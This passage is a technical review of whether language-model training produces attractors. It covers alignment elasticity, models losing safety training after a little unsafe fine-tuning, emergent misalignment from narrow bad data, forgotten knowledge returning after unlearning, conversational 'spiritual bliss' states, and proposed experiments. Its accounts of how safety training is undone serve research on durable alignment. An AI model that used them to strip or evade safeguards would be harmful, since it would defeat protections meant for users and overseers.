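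where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, new data harm the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

However, the theorem assumes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas in actual fine-tuning the model usually no longer sees the pretraining data. The theorem's result depends on the datasets' sizes, not their order, so it doesn't describe how training history affects a model. The theorem also assumes that the datasets follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation.

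### What the elasticity experiments measured

Ji and colleagues tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier version of itself than forward toward a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each at three points. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward). The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. But the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if earlier versions gave more predictable answers, backward training would have a lower loss even without any pull.

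The rebound experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining.

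A fast drop from a high score isn't surprising, because the one-state system also moves faster when it is further from its fixed point. But that system can't produce the change in order. If the score were the model's whole state, two paths that met would be identical from then on, so the one that started higher could never end up below the other. The extra positive training must therefore have changed something that the score doesn't measure.

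But these experiments measured losses and scored answers, not features. The second round of training also directly rewarded the opposite behaviour, which is enough to explain why the scores fell.

### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models rebound from both safe and unsafe training, whereas a pull towards pretraining should act in only one direction. Models trained to be safe became unsafe again after a little unsafe data, and models trained to misbehave improved after a few steps on harmless data. The length of the first round of training made little difference to how quickly the models returned to their baseline.

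Their theory splits the effect of fine-tuning into two parts. In a simplified case, each answer is a single token, and changing the score of one token doesn't affect the others. Let S be the probability of a good answer, q the distribution over good answers, r the distribution over bad ones and p the distribution in the training data. One step then changes S in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\Big[ \underbrace{-S\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i r_i^2}_{\text{rebound}} + \underbrace{\sum_i (q_i - r_i)\,p_i}_{\text{drive}} \Big]$$

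Suppose S is 0.9 and the bad answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound term is −0.89 if there is only one good answer, but −0.08 if the good answers are also spread over ten tokens. Narrow behaviour should therefore be easier to reverse.

The formula does not refer to the pretrained state. If the training data exactly match the model's current answers, the drive cancels the rebound and S does not change. The "rebound force" described by Huang and colleagues is therefore one part of the ordinary gradient, and it pulls the model back only when the new data differ from those answers.

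Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles. Models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety score. This also happened when the second round used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with no particular connection to safety. The result resembles the return on neutral data in the table above, but they had also trained every model on Alpaca at the start to teach it to follow instructions, so training on it again may have reinforced the earlier behaviour.

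A third round of training gave clearer evidence that a model's earlier training affects how it learns later. Huang and colleagues trained models on one behaviour, reversed it until the score was close to the starting level, and then trained on the original behaviour again. Models with a longer first round relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safety, for misbehaviour and for film reviews in both directions.

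The models had similar scores before the last round, so they must have differed in some other way. Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this difference by itself. Their preferred explanation is that the first round leaves changes in the distributions q and r that don't show up in the overall score S. They didn't measure these distributions or the two forces directly, and their theory covers only limited fine-tuning.

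### Is broad misbehaviour an attractor?

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Some researchers explain this as the model switching to a general bad persona. If so, many kinds of narrow data might push a model into the same state.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with models of 14 to 32 billion weights. They took 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's activations to measure how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.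 Prompting a model to adopt an evil persona produced no such trend.

Soligo and others found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues later found this only for datasets with a similar format. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as program code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

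These results are evidence against the idea that one bad persona attracts every model. Training on the advice datasets might still lead models to a common state, but these datasets resemble one another, so they could produce similar changes without an attractor.

In a later paper that Li and colleagues cite, Soligo and others argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. This could be because training favors simpler solutions. To give bad advice only on medicine, a model has to learn both to give bad advice and when to give it, while a general habit requires no condition. Gradient descent may find the general habit first because it takes a smaller change in the weights.

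A solution can be easier to reach without being an attractor in the strong sense. Researchers could test for this by holding a model at the narrow solution with an extra penalty, then removing the penalty and continuing to train on the same data. If the model stayed narrow after small perturbations, both solutions would be stable, and which one the model settled in would depend on its earlier training. If it always became broadly misaligned, the general solution would be the only stable one on that data. Ordinary feature formation would predict that return to the general solution, even though it would look like a strong pull.

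Even a very fast return can be an artifact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. They also found little evidence of stable internal signatures. A model that follows its latest data both into and out of misalignment behaves more like the one-state system than the two-state one.

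### Why removed concepts can return quickly

Fast relearning doesn't require two stable outcomes either. In the example with the loss (1 − ab)², the weight a builds a feature and b reads it out. The product is correct when both weights are 1. If someone then sets b to zero but leaves a alone, the behaviour disappears completely, yet gradient descent brings the product back to 0.9 in 0.75 units of time. Reaching 0.9 takes 2.28 units when both weights start small, with a product of 0.001. The product has only one stable value in both cases, and relearning is faster because a is still 1.

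Some experiments removed more than the readout. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to label names in text, then disabled the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. DistilBERT's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then recovered to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared in earlier layers, often in neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts.

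Retraining restored the concept's function, but in a different location. The task rewarded recognising place names, so its data explain why the concept returned. It is also unclear how well the method found the important neurons, because in DistilGPT2, disabling the same number of random neurons did more damage than disabling the supposed concept neurons.

Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a 6-billion-weight model scored 78.90 on the material to be forgotten, 0 after unlearning and 78.21 after relearning. A measure of how far its representations had drifted rose from 0 to 31.66 and then fell to 1.04. This near-complete return suggests that unlearning had displaced the knowledge without destroying it. To establish that, the researchers would also need to train a model that had never seen the material and compare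 how quickly the two models learned it.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives better evidence against the data explanation. Forgotten facts came back after training on harmless texts, and similar sentence structure predicted this better than a shared topic did. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the template of the answer, such as the words around a name, and had affected the name less. Training on similar sentences restored the template, and the name came back with it. Since a model can't learn a missing name from sentence structure, the name must have survived in the weights.

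*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes a control that many unlearning studies lack. It compares image classifiers made to forget one class of images with classifiers trained from scratch without that class. Judging by their outputs, the unlearned models had forgotten the class, but their internal representations still differed from those of the retrained models in structured ways. At least for these methods, low accuracy on the forgotten images did not show that the old representation was gone.

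### A lost language leaves a trace

The closest thing to a test of how earlier training affects later learning comes from speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models with 109 million weights on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate the change of language that children adopted from abroad go through. They used English, French and German, and usually switched after 8,400 training steps.

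In the runs that switched from German to French, the models soon lost what they had learned of German. After 4,000 steps of French, the original German decoder predicted the next piece of a word with 25.9% accuracy from the models' processing of the audio, compared with 25.4% from shuffled audio. The models' accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, while models trained only on French reached 93.7%.

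The two groups' internal representations still differed. Plantinga and colleagues compared which German recordings each model represented as similar, a measure that ignores rotations. In the lowest four of the 12 encoder layers, the adopted models remained closer to German models than the French-only models were. This trace of German was small, about 8% of the gap between the low score for models trained on different languages and the high score for models trained on the same language. It stopped shrinking after about 15,000 steps of French.

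The trace also sped up later training on German. The adopted models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French, so starting with English didn't give the same advantage. Swapping the lowest layers between the adopted and French-only models reduced the advantage more than swapping higher layers did.

Plantinga and colleagues deliberately left out the usual learning rate decay, so a falling learning rate can't explain the trace. The runs also satisfy part of the strong claim, since models now training on the same data, with almost the same accuracy, stayed different because of their earlier training. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features become entrenched because higher layers depend on them.

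We lack evidence that training would restore the trace after a disturbance. The model may process French equally well with either version of the low-level sound features. If so, the trace would persist only because nothing in the French data acts against it. More German training also didn't keep strengthening the trace. In three of the four language pairs tested, it was strongest after 5,000 to 6,700 steps and slightly weaker after 8,400.

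### How features change when a model forgets

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a model can forget a feature. The feature can lose strength (fading), become harder to separate from other features (overlap) or lose its connection to later layers (readout misalignment). The paper measures how clearly a layer represents a feature by its allocated capacity, the same quantity as the dimensionality used for Pythia. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the rotation example, halving the length of the second lowers its capacity from 0.74 to 0.41 and raises the first's from 0.74 to 0.92.

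A concept can return when only its readout is misaligned, because later layers can learn to read the feature again. But they can't recover the information that is missing when a feature has lost capacity.

Masip and colleagues also derived how a feature changes in a simple linear model that learns one task after another. A feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient, though weight decay still shrinks it. The features most at risk are those that are active in the new task but contribute differently to its answers than they did to the earlier task's.

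They then used a crosscoder to study an image classifier that learned five pairs of image classes in turn. Accuracy on old pairs fell, and the important features faded more than they overlapped. Rebuilding the readout from the features' new directions restored accuracy on the first pair but improved it little on the others. So fine-tuning can damage the features themselves, and we can't always assume that a representation survives. But this was a small experiment on images, and they didn't retrain the model on the old pairs to see what would return.

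In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of training a model to prefer some answers over others. They used three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and trained a crosscoder on each model before and after this training. Most of the original features remained under every method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) tended to rotate shared features, while Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) weakened many of them, and the effects differed between models.

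This seems to support the idea that alignment training leaves old concepts in place, but the method makes the amount of sharing hard to judge. In most runs, about 95% of the crosscoder's features never became active. Sinha and colleagues forced 6% of the dictionary to be shared between the two models, which is about as many features as were active. For nearly every pair of models, they also counted a feature as specific to the aligned model if its decoder norm was larger there than in the other model, so a feature that had grown only slightly could count as new.

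The weakening under ORPO could also be due to its learning rate, which was ten times that of DPO. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal. They also didn't train the aligned models further, so the study can't show whether any rotated or weakened feature would return.

### Choosing a way to remove an unwanted trait

Each explanation for a returning trait calls for a different remedy. If later data reward the trait, developers can filter the data or add examples that oppose it, and the trait should not return unless later training rewards it again. If the trait's representation survived, opposing data may only hide it again. Developers would have to change the representation, or at least weaken more than one way of expressing it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, varying the sentence structure of the texts used for unlearning made the forgotten facts harder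 to recover.

If training actively restored the trait, removing its representation once wouldn't be enough. Developers would have to move the model far enough to reach another basin, or change the data or learning rate so that the old state became unstable. None of the studies above found that training restored a concept without either a surviving representation or data that might have favoured it, so there is little reason yet to prefer these more demanding remedies.

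Developers can't tell which case they have from a model's answers alone. Huang and colleagues advise against judging alignment only by behaviour, since a model with a normal score may relearn the old behaviour unusually fast. A better check is to train the model briefly on the unwanted trait, do the same with a model that never had it, and compare how fast they learn. If the trait came from fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the comparison. If it came from pretraining, developers would have to pretrain another model without the relevant data, which is currently practical mainly for small models.

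## Are attractors inside a finished model evidence about training?

Much of the work on attractors in language models concerns finished models. Some describes how activations settle as text passes through the layers, and some describes how conversations drift towards the same themes. Each process has its own state and rule for how that state changes, so an attractor in either one need not correspond to an attractor in training.

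| Process | What changes | What stays fixed | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | The data and learning rate, at least for a while | An update on one batch |
| Processing a text | The activations | The weights and the text | One layer |
| Conversation | The text so far | The weights | One message |

Attractors across layers or in conversations might still bear on the strong claim about training, because training sets the weights that produce them.

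### Do layers pull activations towards concepts?

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* treats the layers of a model as contractions. A contraction is a map f that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor q:

$$\| f(x) - f(y) \| \le q\,\| x - y \|, \qquad q < 1$$

For example, f(x) = x/2 + 5 halves the distance between any two numbers. If we start at 2 and keep applying it, we get 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and so on towards 10. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction takes every starting point to the same fixed point.

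The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers. The researchers gave it seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and *The Lord of the Rings*. The prompts shared almost no keywords, but their activations formed four clusters in a two-dimensional plot. The researchers then averaged the activations in each cluster and converted each average into scores for tokens. The top tokens for Harry Potter included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. Those for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Auckland", although the prompts didn't mention New Zealand, where the films were made.

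The averages also affect what a model writes. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. This is good evidence that the averages carry information about a concept, but it doesn't show that the layers pull activations towards the average, because we would expect the same result if the concept were simply a direction in activation space.

Banach's theorem also requires the same map at every step, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights, as Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) point out in *Chaos in reason*. A series of different contractions still brings points closer together, but the points may not settle anywhere. If one layer halves each activation's distance to 10 and the next halves its distance to −10, activations of 2 and 6 become 6 and 8, and then −2 and −1. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1, but both move towards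 10 and then back towards −10.

A system should stay in an attractor once it gets there, but models also have a limited number of layers. The paper chooses the layer where the clusters are best separated, which in Llama is layer 24 for fictional worlds, 19 for programming languages and 18 for literature. By definition, no later layer separates the clusters better, and the state may last only a layer or two.

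The researchers also fitted a contraction for each concept that, when repeated, takes its activations from layer 0 to roughly their positions at layer 24. But the fitting procedure allowed only contractions, so it would have returned one even if the model's layers did something else. The layers also process every concept with the same weights. If together they formed a single contraction of the whole space, repeating it would take Harry Potter and *Star Wars* to the same point. For the concepts to have separate attractors, the layers would have to contract within each concept's region but not between regions.

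Clusters can also form without contraction. Suppose two texts about one topic have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two about another have (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the texts form two obvious clusters around (10, 0) and (−10, 0), but no two texts move closer together. The cosine similarity within each topic rises from 0 to 0.98. The paper uses cosine similarity to choose its layers, so this stretching could look like convergence.

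*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports convergence into "attractor basins" in three model architectures and checks its results against shuffled layers, random embeddings and random labels. These controls make it less likely that the clusters are accidental, but representations that are stretched along directions separating real topics could still pass them.

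Researchers can measure contraction directly by calculating whether each part of a layer enlarges or shrinks a small change in its input. Jaca and colleagues did this for a trained model and found that attention and MLP blocks enlarged small changes, while normalization (the rescaling of activations) and the residual connections counteracted that growth. A layer can therefore contract in some directions and expand in others, and a plot of clusters doesn't show which effect is stronger.

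### What happens to a displaced activation

Researchers can also move an activation away from its normal path and see whether later layers bring it back. Fernando and Guitchounts tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Transformer Dynamics* (2025). They found the two directions along which activations varied most across Wikipedia texts and laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane containing those directions. They then ran the model on a quote from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and replaced the activation at a chosen layer with one from the grid.

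When Fernando and Guitchounts displaced activations at layer 0 or 7, the activations tended to move back towards their original path. Activations displaced at later layers also moved in an orderly way, but not back towards that path.

The early return is interesting because a displacement stays in the residual stream unless later blocks add something that opposes it. However, the experiment used only one prompt, so it can't show that separate concepts have separate basins. Each replacement set the other 4,094 directions to their average values, and a return within the plane doesn't show that the information in those directions was recovered. Attention might have rebuilt part of the activation from earlier tokens if those were left unchanged.

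This result gives little support to concept attractors in the same model. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* places them between layers 16 and 27, but the pull back to the original path appeared near the start of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts call their result preliminary and leave open whether the pull comes from training or from the architecture. Repeating the experiment with random weights would help determine which.

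### Conversations that drift to the same themes

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each message depends on the conversation so far, so the conversation is a dynamical system too. The best-known attractor of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" attractor, which Anthropic described in 2025 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. The company ran 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns between copies of the model. Between 90% and 100% soon turned to consciousness and then to mutual gratitude, and most reached themes such as cosmic unity by the end.

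Conversations sometimes reached the same state from very different starting points, which is some evidence of a basin of attraction. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, only about 13% of interactions reached that state within 50 turns. When the copies could end an open-ended conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage.

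Anthropic writes that the state emerged without intentional training for it. Training could still have produced it as a side effect, since training sets the weights that determine how each reply follows from the previous ones. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the tone would be about 17 times stronger after 30 messages. A small bias in the weights could therefore have a large effect on a conversation, even if training would not restore that bias after someone removed it.

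Not all models settle into this state. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than a particular model. That is hard to reconcile with the three models that mostly did not enter it, especially since two Claude models behaved differently. The similarity between models from different developers is also weak evidence about training, because the models learn from much of the same text. Transcripts of the state have been public since 2025, so some newer models may have learned from them.

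Ko and Geiping looked for attractors with more varied content. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted each message into a vector, and subtracted the average for its topic. Each model's final messages tended to fall in their own region. The regions were similar when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones and when they repeated some debates with three random seeds.

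Their score for the separation of these regions is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages around their own average. If W is the spread and μ the average for each model, the score works out as

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2}{W_A}$$

The plots and repeated runs are better evidence for model-specific regions than the score S. Ko and Geiping treat an S above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored above 1. But S is above 1 for any two groups with some spread, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models they list scored below 2.

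They also paired different models, which pushes each one away from its usual course. The two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. To show that these endpoints are attractors, the researchers would also need to remove the partner partway through and see whether each model returned to its usual region.

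Ko and Geiping also cite an informal attempt to map such states in DeepSeek-V3. Its author gave the model 1,000 long conversations from a public collection, asked after each one which part of it felt "most alive", and grouped the answers into five clusters. A simple classifier given only the original conversation predicted the cluster with an average kappa of 0.505. If the clusters were equally common, the classifier would be correct about 60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

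The author treats the clusters as tentative attractors, but each conversation produced only one answer, so the experiment doesn't show the model settling into anything. Each conversation's topic could explain much of the prediction. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, for example, and one of the clusters was "sensual". A different final question might also have produced different clusters.

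All these conversations used finished models, so they can't show when in training a tendency appeared, let alone whether further training would restore it. The same is true of fine-tuning that gives a model a new persona, unless researchers also track the weights or features afterwards.

### Stable regions that sharpen during training

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied stable regions, which are parts of activation space where small changes hardly affect the model's output. Their work provides a clearer link to training because they repeated their measurements at several checkpoints.

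Their method blends the activations of two prompts. For example, "The house at the end of the street was very" leads one model to predict "quiet", while the same text ending in "in" leads it to predict "a". Let A and B be the two prompts' activations at the last token after the first layer. The researchers replaced A with a mixture of A and B, ran the remaining layers on the first prompt, and measured how far the final activation moved:

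$$d(\alpha) = \big\| F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha (B - A)\big) \big\|$$

F stands for the remaining layers, and α takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a curve that ends at 1. If the output changed in proportion to α, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. If the output stayed the same until α = 0.45 and had changed completely by α = 0.55, the curve would be flat at both ends, with a slope of 10 in between.

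For prompts with different meanings, the curves were flat, then jumped, then were flat again. For similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curves were close to straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably lie in the same region.

They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Larger models had sharper jumps. In OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the curves were almost straight before training and grew sharper during it. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model. The researchers saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

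The curves alone don't show whether a model was gaining new regions or sharpening the boundaries of old ones. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues mapped flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space at five checkpoints, from the untrained model to one trained on 2.75 trillion tokens. Smooth gradients developed into distinct regions with sharper boundaries, and some existing regions seemed to split, so both processes may contribute.

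A flat curve is still weaker evidence than contraction, because it measures each change relative to the whole distance between the two outputs. Suppose A and B start 1 apart and their final activations are 50 apart. If moving a tenth of the way from A to B shifts the output by 0.5, that is only 1% of the full change, so the curve looks flat. But the displacement has grown fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5. This matters in practice because activations often grow as they pass through the layers, as Fernando and Guitchounts found in Llama.

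### Why training might build such regions

Stable regions could help a model correct errors, such as the interference between features in superposition. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies this idea by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, so that a change in length can't explain the response. Earlier work it cites found that the flat part of the response becomes more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, as we would expect if several layers each removed part of the error. Removing errors should improve the model's predictions and so lower the loss, which means ordinary feature formation can explain why error correction develops.

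*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* found a related change using two numbers to describe each document's activations. The first measures how far the document's average activation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread among its own tokens. The second is roughly the number of directions over which its tokens spread. In eight trained models from five families, both numbers entered the same small range within the first few layers and stayed there. Most of the 156 runs with random weights in the layers drifted away from that range.

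The researchers then fitted a rule for how these numbers change from layer to layer. Near the centre of the range, the rule for untrained networks pulls the numbers back in one direction and pushes them away in another, while the rule for trained models pulls them back in both. In Pythia-1.4B, this contraction developed during training.

This is better evidence that training can create attractor-like behaviour across layers, although the fitted rule assumes that different layers have similar effects on similar states. But the attractor isn't a concept, since documents on different topics all move towards the same range. The eight models agree even though they came from four institutions with different data and training methods, as we would expect if training had a single stable outcome.

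A toy model shows how a network could have several attractors across its layers even if training has only one. Suppose a network has six layers, and each changes an activation x to

$$x + k(x - x^3)$$

where k is a weight that training can adjust. If k is zero, the layers do nothing, so 0.2 and 0.6 come out unchanged. If k is 0.5, both come out within 0.005 of 1, and −0.2 and −0.6 come out equally close to −1. The layers now have two attractors with a boundary at 0, much like two stable regions.

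Suppose that k = 0.5 gives the best predictions and training changes k at the rate −2(k − 0.5). This is the one-state rule, so k reaches 0.5 from any starting value. As k rises from zero, the boundary sharpens from one checkpoint to the next. If someone lowers k to 0.2, training brings it back to 0.5, but only because 0.5 gives the best predictions on the current data. If the data changed so that zero became the best value, k would return to zero and both attractors would disappear, however long the model had trained with them.

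## Which measurements would tell an attractor from ordinary feature formation?

Researchers can test the strong claim only on training runs, not on finished models. No standard test exists, so the procedure proposed here combines published methods for perturbing one of two identical copies of a model, tracking a feature in both, and measuring how the perturbed copy recovers. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure.

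### Choosing a concept and its controls

The concept should cover several tokens that start from unrelated vectors, and be rare enough that researchers can remove its text from the training data. For Pythia-160M, musical instruments would be a reasonable choice. A word list ("violin", "trumpet", "cello") would find most examples, but it should leave out ambiguous words such as "organ". The researchers would collect a few thousand sentences that name an instrument and an equal number that don't. They would use half the sentences to find the feature and build the pushes, and the other half for measurement. If SAEs trained with different seeds don't all find an instrument feature, the researchers should pick another concept.

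Researchers also need control features, perhaps for birds or fabrics, that match the instrument feature in how often they are active, how strongly they activate, and how much the loss rises without them. Common features tend to last longer whether or not they are attractors, so a difference between the instrument feature and badly matched controls would be weak evidence for an attractor.

Researchers can first test a measurement procedure on a toy model, which takes little compute. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) uses a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and rebuilds them, then trains it further to suppress one feature. The features are the inputs themselves, so the researchers know what the network should contain without relying on an SAE. A procedure that can't track features in this network won't work on a language model.

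### Three distances

Each test compares the concept in a pushed branch with the same concept in an undisturbed copy. Three distances cover its firing pattern, its causal effect and its position among other features:

$$D_{\text{fire}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(s, s'), \qquad D_{\text{cause}} = |\Delta L - \Delta L'|$$

$$D_{\text{angle}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \big(\cos(d, r_j) - \cos(d', r'_j)\big)^2}$$

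The list s contains the feature's strengths on the held-out texts, and ΔL is the rise in loss on instrument texts when the feature is removed. The vector d is the feature's direction, and each r is the direction of one of J reference features unrelated to instruments. A prime marks quantities from the undisturbed copy.

Before computing the firing pattern, the researchers should align the two sets of activations with a Procrustes rotation fitted on text without instruments. This matters most when they compare models with different seeds. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each. The median cosine between activations was almost exactly zero for models with different seeds, and between 0.82 and 0.96 for models that shared a seed and differed in one piece of training text.

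The causal effect of one component can understate how well the model handles the concept. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies an attention head that lowers the score of a name the text has already used. In a 160-million-weight model, replacing the head's output with its average cut the preference for the correct name from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still chose correctly 78% of the time. So researchers should also record the model's overall loss on instrument texts.

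Researchers should fit the SAE on the checkpoint from which the branches start, before any push. Fitting it on the final checkpoint, or choosing a feature because it is strong there, makes the end of training look like an attractor. But an old SAE can miss a feature that has moved. Järve and colleagues therefore also train a new SAE at each point and keep the higher similarity score. This makes features seem present more often, so it would be better to report both scores when testing for return.

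### What every branch needs

Each perturbed training run needs an unperturbed copy trained on the same batches in the same order. Speck and Shepard compared digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that their copies were identical until they changed one.

Comparing the damaged model with an undamaged twin separates recovery from the benefit of extra training. When Lo and colleagues disabled random neurons in DistilGPT2, the model's score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, then rose to 0.453 after eight passes through the data. The final score is higher than the original, so some of the rise may come from extra training that would also have improved an undamaged model. A twin trained for the same eight passes would show how much.

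A second control is a push of equal size in a random direction. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, each changed model had seen one unusual passage. By the end of training, the loss of some changed models differed from their twins' by 0.052 on a passage they had never seen. Any disturbance can cause such drift, and a researcher who compared each model only with its twin would have mistaken it for an effect of the unusual passage. The random push should be the same size as the concept push in each layer. Kwok and colleagues similarly scaled their random noise to each layer's initial weights so that it wouldn't affect some layers disproportionately.

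The learning rate should stay constant while the branches run. At step 20,000, Pythia-160M's rate is still about 96% of its peak, so holding it there changes little. If the saved checkpoint lacks the optimizer's running averages, the researchers need to rebuild them by training before the branches start. *Hidden not Deleted* resets the optimizer and trains for 3,000 steps before intervening. Pythia would need fewer steps, because its slower average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so less than 1% of the starting value remains after 100 steps.

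### Test 1: return after a small push

The researchers copy the checkpoint and find the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss on instrument sentences. They subtract the part of this direction that also raises the loss on ordinary text, then move one copy's weights a short way along what remains. *Perturbation* (2026) instead pushes the model by training it on a single corrupting example, such as "glam" in place of "duck" in "A ___ quacks", and measures how far the change spreads to other sentences. Measuring the spread in the same way would show whether a push had affected instruments in general or only one word.

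Both copies then train on, and the return is

$$R = 1 - \frac{D(T)}{D(0)}$$

where D(0) is the distance just after the push and D(T) the distance after T steps. A value of 1 means full return, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the copies moved further apart. If D falls from 0.40 to 0.10, R is 0.75. If randomly pushed copies, which start with almost no difference in the instrument feature, also end 0.08 apart, then only 0.02 of the final distance comes from the push to the concept, and the corrected return is 0.95.

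R depends heavily on what D measures. Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. Fifty steps later, models that had seen an invented passage predicted it better than models that had seen another passage, by 0.039. By the end of training the gap had shrunk to 0.0095, too small to distinguish from zero, so R is at least roughly 0.76. But over the same period, the distance between the changed models' weights and those of their twins grew from 1.38 to 236.9, which gives an R of about −171.

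Ordinary feature formation and a conceptual attractor both predict an R near 1. If the feature persists only because nothing in the data acts on it, R should be near 0. Test 1 can therefore rule out this last explanation, but it can't distinguish an attractor from ordinary feature formation.

Applying the formula to DistilBERT's overall score in the experiment by Lo and colleagues gives an R of 0.98 after two passes. However, disabling half of the model's neurons is a large push.

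### Test 2: the share that returns as the push grows

The next step is to repeat the experiment with larger pushes. For each push size σ, the researchers count how many of n branches return:

$$B(\sigma) = \frac{\text{number of branches with } R > 0.8}{n}$$

Under ordinary feature formation, B should stay near 1 until the push is large enough to damage the whole model, although larger pushes may take longer to repair. If the concept is an attractor with a limited basin, B should drop at some push size while the model's general performance still recovers. The random pushes and the pushes to control concepts show how much damage to expect at each size.

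A branch that hasn't returned might be on a plateau, so a low B alone doesn't establish a second stable state. To check, researchers should let these branches run until their measurements stop changing, then give each one a small push. If the branches go back to their new state, and their loss is about as low as before, the same data allow two stable outcomes. This would be the most direct evidence for the strong claim.

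Eight branches per size would be enough to detect a sharp drop but could miss a rare second outcome. Even if all eight return, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

### Test 3: removing the data and restoring them

The third test looks for hysteresis. The researchers reduce the amount of instrument text in stages, for example to 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% of its normal level, and then raise it again through the same stages. If m is the feature's causal effect and p the share of instrument text, the average gap between the two directions is

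$$H = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_{\text{down}}(p_k) - m_{\text{up}}(p_k)}{m_0}$$

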